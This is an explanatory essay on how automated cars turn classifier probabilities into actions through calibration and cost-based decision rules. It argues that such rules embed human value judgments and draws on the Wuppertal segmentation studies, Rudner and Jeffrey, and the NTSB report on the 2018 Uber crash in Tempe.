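# Human values and probabilities in AI decision rules: the case of automated driving

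## Probabilities, decisions and how an automated car works

An automated car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. The software uses models that output probabilities to identify what is on the street ahead. Suppose the camera system gives one object a 51% probability of being "road" and a 49% probability of being "human". The car must then keep going, brake hard, or slow down until the next images arrive. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) use this case in *What Should AI See?* to show the problem with choosing the more probable class. The car would treat the object as road and keep going, but if the 49% is accurate, nearly half of such objects are people.

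Most people would brake because they think hitting a person is far worse than stopping for nothing. The difference of two percentage points hardly matters to them. A car also needs to weigh these outcomes, using numbers that someone has to supply. Who will supply them, and how, is an open question.

### What a classifier puts out

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The ones in cars are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose parameters engineers fit to labelled examples. For each input the network computes one raw score z per class, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

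pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The results each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With two classes, a gap of 0.04 between the raw scores gives results of 51% and 49%.

For street scenes, the network usually does this for every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation. Much of this research relies on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 European cities. It has 19 classes, including road, sidewalk, building and person, so the network outputs 19 probabilities for each pixel. A later step picks one class per pixel and produces a coloured map of the street. The "object" in the opening scene is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar probabilities.

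The softmax formula makes these numbers add up to 1, but it doesn't guarantee that they match the world. When they do match, the model is calibrated. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains this with a weather forecast: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Similarly, a classifier should be right on about seven of ten inputs whose top class gets 0.7, and if it is right on only four, it is badly overconfident. In the driving case, one could collect a hundred objects that got 49% for "human" and count how many were people. If 49 were, the figure is sound. If 70 were, the software understates the danger, and "road" was the wrong choice even for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible.

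The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 80 pixels have a confidence of 0.9 and 68 of them (85%) are classified correctly, a gap of 0.05, while 20 pixels have a confidence of 0.6 and 10 of them (50%) are classified correctly, a gap of 0.10. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

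That is close to the error of a real network. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.063 for a single network on Cityscapes. Averaging the probabilities of five networks and then applying a simple correction reduced the error to about 0.01. The correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, fitted on 50 images kept out of training. So calibration is imperfect before correction but fairly easy to improve, at least on images that resemble those used for the fitting. It stays weaker where objects meet. A variant of the measure that takes distance from an object's edge into account was still at about 0.07 after the correction.

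Temperature scaling also never changes the order of the classes, so a car that always acts on the most likely class would behave exactly the same before and after it. Better probabilities help only if a later step in the system uses the probabilities themselves.

The standard measure of calibration uses only the top probability, which in the opening scene is the 51% for road, and ignores the 49% for human. Pavlovic gives the example of two models that favour "no creature" with equal confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". The standard measure treats the two outputs as identical, though one might well want a self-driving car to act differently on them. Stricter definitions of calibration check each class separately. Good calibration also doesn't prove that software is useful. Software that gave every object the same probability of being human,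 equal to the overall share of humans on the street, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish humans from other objects.

### Why a probability does not settle what to do

Even if the calibration is perfect and the 49% is a reliable frequency, it doesn't determine what the car should do. Two people who hear the same forecast of 30% rain can sensibly differ about taking an umbrella if one of them is wearing a suit. Similarly, if the 49% in the opening scene were for "plastic bag" instead of "human", emergency braking would be silly, because the consequences of a mistake would be different.

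A decision rule turns the probabilities into one class or one action. Nearly all of today's image software uses the most-probable-class rule by default. This rule makes the fewest mistakes overall, but Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that it gives every mistake the same weight, even when the software mistakes a person for road instead of road for a person. A cost-based rule instead assigns a number to each kind of mistake and picks the class with the lowest expected cost. With two classes, this amounts to setting a threshold, so the software might report a human whenever the probability exceeds 10% instead of 50%.

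The 2019 paper argues that better networks will not remove the problem, because any probabilistic output needs a decision rule, however good the technology. That logic is hard to dispute, but how much the choice of rule matters in practice depends on how often the probabilities are ambiguous. When the network gives 99.99% for road, almost any sensible rule returns "road". Rules give different results when an object is half hidden behind a parked van, or far off in poor light. Better networks will make such ambiguous cases rarer but will not eliminate them.

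### Counting the mistakes

On a street with ten pedestrians, the software might report eleven, with eight of the reports correct. The two pedestrians it missed are false negatives, and the three reports where there was nobody are false positives. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the software found, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that were correct, here 8 out of 11, or about 73%.

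Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With invented but plausible numbers for the same street:

| Threshold for "human" | Reports | Correct reports | False negatives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 80% | 73% |
| 10% | 25 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 40% |

All three rows use the same network. A better network would improve the results in every row, but somebody would still have to choose a row. In the bottom row, which looks like the safe choice, the car brakes for fifteen pedestrians who are not there. Chan and colleagues call the quality at stake practicability. They consider it a moral as well as a commercial matter because, even if automated cars can reduce harm on the roads, they won't do so if they brake too readily for anyone to use them.

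Segmentation researchers mostly count pixels rather than people, so their figures need careful reading. In the 2019 study a strong network of the time, under the most-probable-class rule, found about 95% of the person pixels in the part of the image where the road usually lies, and about 90% of the pixels it labelled "person" were correct. The pixels it missed belonged mostly to people partly hidden behind cars or around corners, so the 95% figure does not mean that it missed one pedestrian in twenty. Counting whole people requires a convention for when a person has been detected. In 2022 the Wuppertal group counted a person as detected if the network had found more than half of that person's pixels, and noted that other cut-offs are possible.

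### From the image to the steering wheel

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design of an automated car as a chain of steps, with classification near the start. Sensors collect raw data, and perception turns the data into objects with a class, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses the car's path and speed, and a control step converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. If a pedestrian stood at the kerb twenty metres ahead, perception would classify her as a human, prediction might give a fair chance that she steps into the lane, and the planner would slow the car.

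Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the links between these steps brittle, because engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and the planner may work from simplified summaries that leave out much of what the sensors picked up. In the 51/49 case, for example, if perception passes on only the word "road", the planner doesn't receive the 49% and has no basis for driving cautiously.

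*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested the benefit of passing information about uncertainty to a driving program. The researchers trained programs in a simulator to cover 150 metres of straight road as fast as possible without a collision, behind two cars that braked now and then. They deleted some of the other vehicles from the program's map of the road. A program that got no warning learned to drive defensively all the time. When the researchers added a signal showing which vehicles were missing, the program adapted to the situation and in general finished sooner, while still allowing for the danger. The signal was always correct, which no real perception system can guarantee, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the benefit.

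The 51/49 scene simplifies driving in other ways too. A real car may carry radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and one of these will often detect a solid object in the lane even if the camera image is unclear. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the camera, and they note that the planner can compensate for some perception errors. A real car also decides repeatedly. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, stresses that automated driving is a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, each taking account of earlier observations and likely future states. For example, a car can ease off the accelerator, gather a few more images and then decide.

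All of this makes the fatal version of the scene rarer, but the risks must still be weighed. Deciding how much to slow down for a 49% chance that a person is there, or a 5% chance, requires the same judgment in smaller steps.

Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network that turns camera images into steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system has worked this way since 2024. Other systems train all the parts together but still represent recognisable objects at an intermediate stage. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this design for the company's driverless taxis.

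### Values, stakeholders and the thesis

"Value" is used narrowly in this debate to mean a judgment of how much one outcome matters against another, such as how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one collision with a pedestrian. Any answer to that question is a value, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In the simulator study by Grabowsky and colleagues, the program earned points for speed and lost the same fixed number of points for a collision as for running out of time. That is a reasonable shortcut for a deliberately simple test. On a street, treating the two as equally bad would be outrageous, and that judgment would be one constant among many in the code.

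Such constants matter to everyone the car's decisions affect. Passengers want to arrive and prefer to avoid hard braking on the way. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear much of the risk without having chosen the car or its settings. Manufacturers have to sell a car that works and answer for it when it fails, and regulators decide whether it may drive. These groups have no reason to agree on which row of the table above to choose.

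The central thesis is that an automated car cannot avoid value judgments, because acting on probabilities requires a rule that treats some errors as worse than others. The system should learn those judgments from the people affected, including its users and other stakeholders, instead of running on probabilities alone.

The thesis goes back to a group around the mathematicians Robin Chan and Hanno Gottschalk at the University of Wuppertal, working with colleagues at Volkswagen and, later, at the Ruhr University Bochum. The part about rules comes from their 2019 paper, where they argued that choosing a decision rule means, in the long run, weighing human lives against other considerations, and that nobody should make this choice on purely technical grounds. The part about learning from people comes from their 2022 paper, at the start of a discussion of how well members of the public had coped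 with a survey on the subject. Both papers are more cautious than the thesis. The 2019 paper does not defend any particular way of choosing the rule, and the 2022 paper neither recommends nor advises against using the survey's numbers in a car.

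## How error costs turn a probability into a decision

A cost-based rule combines the network's probabilities with a cost matrix, which assigns a number to every way of being wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave this idea the form that machine learning researchers still use, and explained it with credit cards. A bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is most likely honest, because one fraud costs it far more than one annoyed customer. The bank then acts as if the less probable possibility were true, as does a car that brakes when the network gives a 49% probability that there is a pedestrian ahead.

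### Computing the expected cost

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to class y for image x, and let c(k, y) be the cost of predicting class k when the truth is y. Correct predictions cost nothing. The software doesn't know the truth, but it can work out what each prediction would cost on average:

expected cost of k = Σᵧ c(k, y) · p(y|x)

The sum runs over every class that might be true. The software computes this sum for each possible prediction k and outputs the k with the lowest total.

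Chan and colleagues (2022) give the example of an image patch that has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. They assume that mistaking the dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, so they assign these errors costs of 2 and 1.

- Predicting "street": 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- Predicting "dog": 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The software outputs "dog", although street is more probable. If the network had given the dog only 30%, the sums would be 0.6 for "street" and 0.7 for "dog", and the output would be "street".

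Multiplying both costs by 50 turns the expected costs of 0.8 and 0.6 into 40 and 30, and "dog" still has the lower expected cost. The costs in any matrix therefore need no unit, because a common factor multiplies every expected cost equally. Whoever fills in the matrix has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed person. That may be just as uncomfortable as putting a price on a life in euros, which the matrix doesn't require.

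Setting the cost of correct predictions to zero doesn't change the decision, even though braking hard for a real pedestrian also throws the passengers forward. Adding or subtracting a constant from all the costs for one true class shifts the expected cost of every prediction by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If braking for a real person costs 2 and driving on costs 1,000, subtracting 2 from both gives 0 and 998. Each entry is then the extra cost of being wrong compared with being right.

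The options don't have to be classes either. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a doctor looking at a brain scan. The truth is "tumour" or "no tumour", but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. A car could use the same arithmetic, here with invented costs:

| Action | Cost if it is a human | Cost if it is road |
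|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 100 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 10 |

At a 49% probability of "human", the expected cost is 490 for keeping going, 49.5 for slowing down and 5.1 for braking hard. The car chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, so it brakes hard. At 5%, the costs are 50, 5.95 and 9.5, so it slows down. At 0.05%, it keeps going.

The Wuppertal papers apply the rule only to classes. This makes the costs harder to set, because the harm from a wrong label depends on what the planner does with it. Labeling an empty patch of road "human" is a nuisance if the planner slows gently, but dangerous if it brakes hard with a truck close behind.

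### Equal costs are still costs

Suppose that every mistake has the same cost, λ. Predicting class k is then wrong whenever any other class is true, so its expected cost is λ times the sum of all the other probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, that sum is 1 − p(k|x):

expected cost of k = λ · (1 − p(k|x))

When all errors have the same cost, the class with the highest probability has the lowest expected cost, so minimizing expected cost means choosing the most probable class. In the dog example, if each error has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.4 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the software outputs "street".

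Software that always picks the most probable class implicitly uses a cost matrix with zeros on the diagonal and the same number everywhere else. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), an overview from the Wuppertal group, calls this default "merely one example of a cost-based decision rule". The engineer may have no opinion about costs, but the car behaves as if someone had judged a missed pedestrian to be no worse than a needless stop.

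Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is based on the same cost matrix. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), a court system that optimised its predictions for accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. A team that picks its network by accuracy and then runs it with the default rule assumes equal costs in both steps. The team could instead score the network by its average cost. Ferrer notes that statistics textbooks all describe this measure but machine learning papers rarely use it. In speech technology, however, researchers who build systems to verify a speaker's identity have long reported it as standard.

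Statisticians generally use "Bayes" for the rule that minimizes expected cost, whatever the costs are. Ferrer calls the output of this rule the "Bayes decision", and *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) defines the "Bayes-optimal classifier" as the one with the lowest expected cost. The Wuppertal papers use "Bayes decision rule" only for the case where all errors have equal costs. A reader of both literatures could easily conclude that the Wuppertal group rejects the general rule, which it actually recommends considering.

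### Two classes and a threshold

With only two classes, human and road, the whole calculation shrinks to a single threshold. Let p be the probability of "human", a the cost of a miss and b the cost of a false alarm. Predicting "road" costs a · p on average, and predicting "human" costs b · (1 − p). The software should report a human when the second is smaller:

b · (1 − p) < a · p

b < (a + b) · p

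p > b / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, so that a = 1000 and b = 1, the threshold is 1/1001, just under 0.1%.

The formula can also be solved for the cost ratio. A threshold t implies a ratio a/b of (1 − t)/t, so a threshold of 10% means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 80% means that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which few people would accept. An engineer who adjusts the threshold until the test drives feel right has implicitly chosen a cost ratio.

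In the 51/49 scene, the software reports a human if a miss is more than 51/49, or about 1.04, times as bad as a false alarm. Practically everyone would say it is, so the scene rules out treating the two errors as equally bad but doesn't settle how much worse a miss is. The difficult cases have much lower probabilities of a human. At 1%, the decision depends on whether a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

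Low thresholds also require more accurate probabilities. Ferrer points out that b/(a + b) is the best threshold only if the network is calibrated. Suppose the raw score for "road" exceeds the one for "human" by 7.5. The softmax then gives "human" a probability of 0.055%, which is below 1/1001, so the software reports road. Temperature scaling with a factor of 1.5 reduces the gap to 5 and raises the probability to 0.67%, so the software reports a human. Such small probabilities are also laborious to check, because only about one in a thousand objects with a stated probability of 0.1% should turn out to be a person.

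### The maximum likelihood rule

With more classes, a simple kind of cost matrix gives each true class y a single weight w(y), the cost of missing it, regardless of which wrong class the software predicts. The expected cost of predicting k is then the sum of w(y) · p(y|x) over all classes except k, which equals the sum over all classes minus w(k) · p(k|x). The full sum is the same for every prediction, so the class with the largest w(k) · p(k|x) has the lowest expected cost.

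The maximum likelihood rule is a special case in which each class's weight is 1/p(k), where p(k) is the class's frequency in the training data. The software outputs the class with the largest p(k|x) / p(k). Suppose humans make up 1% of the training pixels and road makes up 40%. If a pixel has a 5% probability of being "human" and a 95% probability of being "road", "human" scores 0.05/0.01 = 5 and "road" scores 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4, so the software reports a human. By Bayes' theorem, p(k|x) / p(k) equals p(x|k) / p(x). Since p(x) is the same for all classes, the rule selects the class with the highest likelihood, p(x|k), which is the class for which such an image is most typical, regardless of how common the class is.

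The maximum likelihood rule is appealing for driving because networks tend to favour the classes that are most common in their training data. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) used 20,000 labelled street images belonging to Volkswagen, including images of motorways and country roads. They contained about 13 million person pixels and 1.5 billion pixels of drivable road. With just those two classes, the rule would treat missing a person pixel as about 115 times as bad as mistaking a road pixel for a person, so it would label a pixel as a person when the probability of a person was above roughly 0.9%.

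They trained a network on 19,800 of the images and compared the two rules on the remaining 200. The maximum likelihood rule raised average recall for persons from 48.1% to 73.1% but lowered average precision from 61.1% to 37.4%. The test images contained 368 separate patches of person pixels. The most-probable-class rule produced 289 such patches, and the maximum likelihood rule produced 857.

The team computed the frequencies separately for each position in the image, since the training images never showed pedestrians near the top. This refinement caused some of the extra patches. Dividing by a tiny frequency can inflate a negligible probability, so specks of pavement and traffic island appeared across the upper part of the picture.

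*MetaFusion* (2019) describes the same trade-off, with fewer overlooked objects from rare classes but too many false ones. The group then developed a filter. As Chan (2022) explains in the doctoral thesis *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, the software runs both rules on the same probabilities and compares the results. It then uses the shape, position and uncertainty of each additional "human" patch to discard those that are probably false. This improves the trade-off considerably, because the filter uses information about whole patches that a pixel-by-pixel rule ignores. The filter still needs a cutoff for how doubtful a patch can be before it is discarded.

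The maximum likelihood rule weights classes by their rarity, which is a poor measure of importance. The Wuppertal overview presents the rule as "a way out" of choosing costs, and its attraction is that nobody has to invent a number. In the Volkswagen test, however, it boosted information signs along with people because both were rare. If the training images had come from a crowded shopping street, the cost of missing a pedestrian would have fallen, which is hard to defend. Pixel counts also depend on size, so a child would in effect need a separate class to get more weight than an adult.

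A defender could answer that the maximum likelihood rule doesn't specify any costs. Ferrer shows that in the two-class case, only the product of a class's cost and its frequency affects the decision, so the rule can also be read as assuming that costs are equal and all classes are equally common. The values are then the same as in the default rule, but the assumption about frequencies is false for any real street. Neither reading gives a good reason to use the rule in a car, though it may work better than the default for someone who mostly worries about missed pedestrians.

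### Three cost matrices on one network

Later in 2019 the group tested what happens when people set the costs deliberately. Chan and colleagues took DeepLabv3+, a strong segmentation network that others had already trained on Cityscapes, and changed only the final step, which turns the network's probabilities into classes. A different approach is to weight errors during training. Volkswagen's research division partly funded Chan and colleagues' study.

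A full matrix for 19 classes would need 342 costs, so the researchers sorted the classes into six groups:

- road
- other flat ground, such as sidewalks
- static objects, such as buildings, walls and poles
- information, meaning traffic lights and signs
- humans, including riders
- dynamic objects, meaning cars, trucks, buses and trains

Confusing two classes within a group, such as a car and a truck, had a cost of only 0.1. The sky was excluded by setting the cost of predicting it so high that the software never did, on the grounds that overlooking it is not dangerous.

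They then wrote two matrices by hand, using powers of ten. The "altruistic" one gives priority to everyone on the street and above all to people on foot. The "egoistic" one considers only the safety and comfort of the passenger. The third matrix was the equal-cost one, which they call "robotistic". Six of the entries show the contrast:

| Mistake | Altruistic | Egoistic | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
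| Human taken for road | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Road taken for human | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Human taken for static object | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Static object taken for human | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Static object taken for road | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Road taken for static object | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers measured recall and precision in the part of the image where road is the most frequent class, roughly the space directly ahead of the car:

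| Costs | Recall, persons | Precision, persons | Recall, buildings | Precision, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 93.65% | 22.56% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 99.93% | 15.15% |
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 94.94% | 80.99% |

Recall for person pixels in the sidewalk area was even lower under the egoistic costs, at 54.81%, but still 99.86% under the altruistic costs.

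In the street figures, for every 1,000 real person pixels, the decision rule misses about 50 and adds 107 false ones with equal costs. With altruistic costs, it misses about 2 and adds 1,429. Switching to altruistic costs therefore adds about 27 false pixels for each real one recovered. Going by these two error counts alone, the altruistic matrix is preferable to the equal one only if a missed pixel is more than about 27 times as bad as a false one.

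Some of these errors matter much more than others. In the January study, the two rules disagreed mostly along the edges of objects, where the maximum likelihood rule made people slightly too large. A rim of false "human" pixels around a real pedestrian is harmless and probably accounts for part of the 1,429. It can't account for all of them, because Chan and colleagues also mapped the false patches that touched no real person, and the altruistic costs produced far too many of those. In return, the altruistic costs left almost no person entirely undetected.

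The egoistic matrix assigns a cost of 10 to each confusion between human and road, so in the 51/49 scene it gives the same answer as the default. It misses people mainly because of the costs it assigns to confusing them with static objects. Mistaking a wall for a human costs 1,000, while the reverse costs 1, so between those two classes the software reports a human only if the probability of a human is above 99.9%. If an object gets 50% for "road", 49% for "human" and 1% for "static", the expected costs of reporting each class are 14.9, 15 and about 5.5, so the software reports a static object.

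That also explains why only 15% of the "building" pixels were correct. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a wall would presumably still try to avoid a collision, although it wouldn't predict that the pedestrian might move. The fall in recall to 70% is therefore a real change in perception, but it doesn't mean that the car would hit 30% of people for the sake of the passenger's comfort.

The researchers also tried mixtures, such as half altruistic and half equal, and plotted the results on a triangle with one pure matrix at each corner. Recall for persons and for buildings varied markedly across the triangle. However, distance in the triangle is a poor guide to how far the threshold moves. If every error in the equal-cost matrix costs 1, a half-and-half mixture with the altruistic matrix puts the costs of the two human–road confusions at 500.5 and 1, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%.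 Even a mixture that is nine-tenths equal has a threshold of only about 1%.

Multiplying every entry in a cost matrix by the same positive number doesn't change the decisions that matrix produces, but it does change how much the matrix counts when added to another. For example, filling the equal-cost matrix with thousands instead of ones would move the threshold of the half-and-half mixture to 33%.

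The researchers made up all the numbers in the altruistic and egoistic matrices. They call both matrices "ad hoc", warn that neither accurately represents the attitude it is named after, and add that far more extreme ones are possible. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of costs can greatly change a good network's output, but it doesn't show what an actual altruist or egoist would want.

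Error costs are still normally set by hand. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, assigns costs of 1, 5 and 25 to a robot's detour, near miss and collision, and describes this as "a reasonable engineering judgement". Ferrer recommends consulting experts in the task, and the Wuppertal group later asked the public about costs.

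The network is also out of date. Researchers usually rank segmentation networks by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over all classes. DeepLabv3+ scored 79.55% in the 2019 study. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, list 83.3% for a later network, Mask2Former, and *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) gives 86.7% for a version of Mask2Former built on a much larger image model. A current network would probably make fewer mistakes, but lowering the threshold for "human" still could not reduce recall, because with two classes a lower threshold can only add pixels to those already reported as human.

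## The argument that automated driving requires human values

If no cost matrix is neutral, somebody has to choose the numbers in it. The case for turning to the people affected goes roughly like this:

1. An automated car has to act while it is uncertain about what is around it.
2. Any rule for acting under uncertainty implies costs for the possible errors.
3. In traffic, those costs weigh injury to some people against injury, delay or a less usable car for others.
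4. Weighing such things is a moral matter.
5. The default rule weighs them too, so keeping it is also a choice.
6. Therefore the costs should come from the people affected.

Chan and colleagues make most of these points in their 2022 paper, although they don't present them as a proof. The first five hold up well with one small correction, but the sixth doesn't follow from them.

### From uncertainty to a moral choice

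Hardly anyone disputes that an automated car has uncertain information about its surroundings. Roff lists some of the causes: sensors have a limited range, objects hide other objects, and the street changes while the software is still processing the last reading.

The claim that any rule implies error costs is slightly too strong. Every threshold between two classes implies a cost ratio, but with more classes, some rules match no cost matrix. One example is a rule that always picks the second most probable class, and a set of special cases that engineers added after test drives could easily be another. But the argument still works with the weaker claim that any sensible rule accepts more errors of one kind to have fewer of another.

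An absolute rule, such as never taking any risk of hitting a person, would prevent the car from driving at all. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so it gives every patch of road some probability of being a person. Anyone who lets the car drive has therefore accepted some probability as small enough.

The two errors harm different people. A miss harms the pedestrian, while a needless stop harms the passengers and the driver behind. Chan and colleagues say that speed, fuel efficiency and privacy, as well as practicability, may also affect the balance.

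These trade-offs are moral in a fairly modest sense, because some people bear a risk so that others can have something they want. Every speed limit makes the same kind of trade-off. Software is unusual in how easily an engineer can make the choice without noticing, by leaving the default rule in place.

### Why the last step needs another premise

The first five steps establish that somebody makes a moral judgment when setting the costs, but not who that should be. Chan and colleagues list as candidates the software engineer, the company, a philosopher with a doctorate in ethics, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public. Several of these have some claim to the role. Safety engineers, unlike most pedestrians, know how often a needless stop ends in a rear-end collision. Manufacturers have to answer for the results. Legislators have a mandate from voters, who can remove them.

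To conclude that the values should come from the people affected, the argument needs another premise. One possibility is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how large it is. That is plausible, but an elected parliament might satisfy it without any survey. Another is that nobody else knows how these people weigh the outcomes. This makes the public a source of information, which experts could use without giving the public the final word. The two premises call for quite different procedures, and the thesis that a car should learn its values from people is compatible with both.

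Chan and colleagues also report an analogy by the philosopher Jason Millar. Doctors have to obtain a patient's informed consent to decisions at the end of life, and in Millar's view engineers likewise shouldn't decide alone what a car does when its passenger's life is at stake. The analogy works for passengers. It works less well for pedestrians, because a patient's choice concerns mainly the patient, while a passenger's choice of settings would also bind everyone on the street. (Whether public opinion has any moral authority in the first place is a separate dispute.)

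### Rudner, Jeffrey and the doctor who reads the output

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) observed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though the evidence is never complete. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

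Rudner worried most about value judgments that nobody notices. He wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept before detonating the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone had consciously asked that question. In Rudner's view, a scientist who makes such decisions by intuition or habit leaves part of the method uncontrolled and so isn't being objective. The same criticism applies to a team that deploys the most-probable-class rule because it came with the software library.

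Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He answered that anyone who reports a probability of 90% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) defended the reply anyway. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a monkey. The same probability may be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives both the probability, each can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be in their own case. Jeffrey answered Rudner by saying that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses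 about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. One was that science books state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

Jeffrey's division of labour suits a lot of medical software. A program only has to report a 12% probability of a tumour, because a doctor will discuss it with the patient, and patients with the same probability may decide differently. But nobody in a driverless taxi reads the 49% for "human". At 45 mph the car covers 20 metres every second, so code has to determine from the probability how hard to brake. Whoever writes that code therefore makes the value judgment that Jeffrey left to the physician.

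Part of Jeffrey's argument still holds. The car may respond to the same street scene by steering, slowing down or braking hard, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. That is a good reason for the perception software to give the planner probabilities instead of a single label. Doing so moves the value judgment to the planner, where it fits better, but doesn't remove it. Jeffrey also acknowledged that scientists could make a separate decision for each use. He noted that in industrial quality control everyone usually knows what the test is for, and car makers likewise know what the perception software's output is for.

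He discussed one rule that requires no probabilities of what is true, the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald. In its simplest form, it picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In the earlier example, the worst result costs 1,000 if the car keeps going, 100 if it slows down and 10 if it brakes hard, so the rule picks hard braking, however unlikely it is that a person is there. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism. The rule also still depends on the costs. If a needless emergency stop cost 2,000 instead of 10, the rule would pick slowing down.

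Philosophers still disagree about how much of Rudner's argument is sound. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics were partly right but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly on the grounds that public decisions differ from private ones. An engineer who writes a braking rule for a whole fleet is arguably closer to making a public decision, since the rule applies to every pedestrian the fleet meets.

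### One second in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test cars did have a human who could step in. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the US. It reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

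| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's class for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
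| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Wait ends; alert sounds and gentle slowdown begins |

The sensors worked, and the software detected her in good time, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. This is an extreme case of the harm that can result when the planner receives only a label.

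The wait at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake fully when that would only make a crash less severe.

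Uber had, in effect, given needless emergency stops a high value in its cost matrix. That isn't absurd on a road with traffic behind, provided someone else responds to the real emergencies. The operator was supposed to do this, but the software didn't alert her when the wait began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

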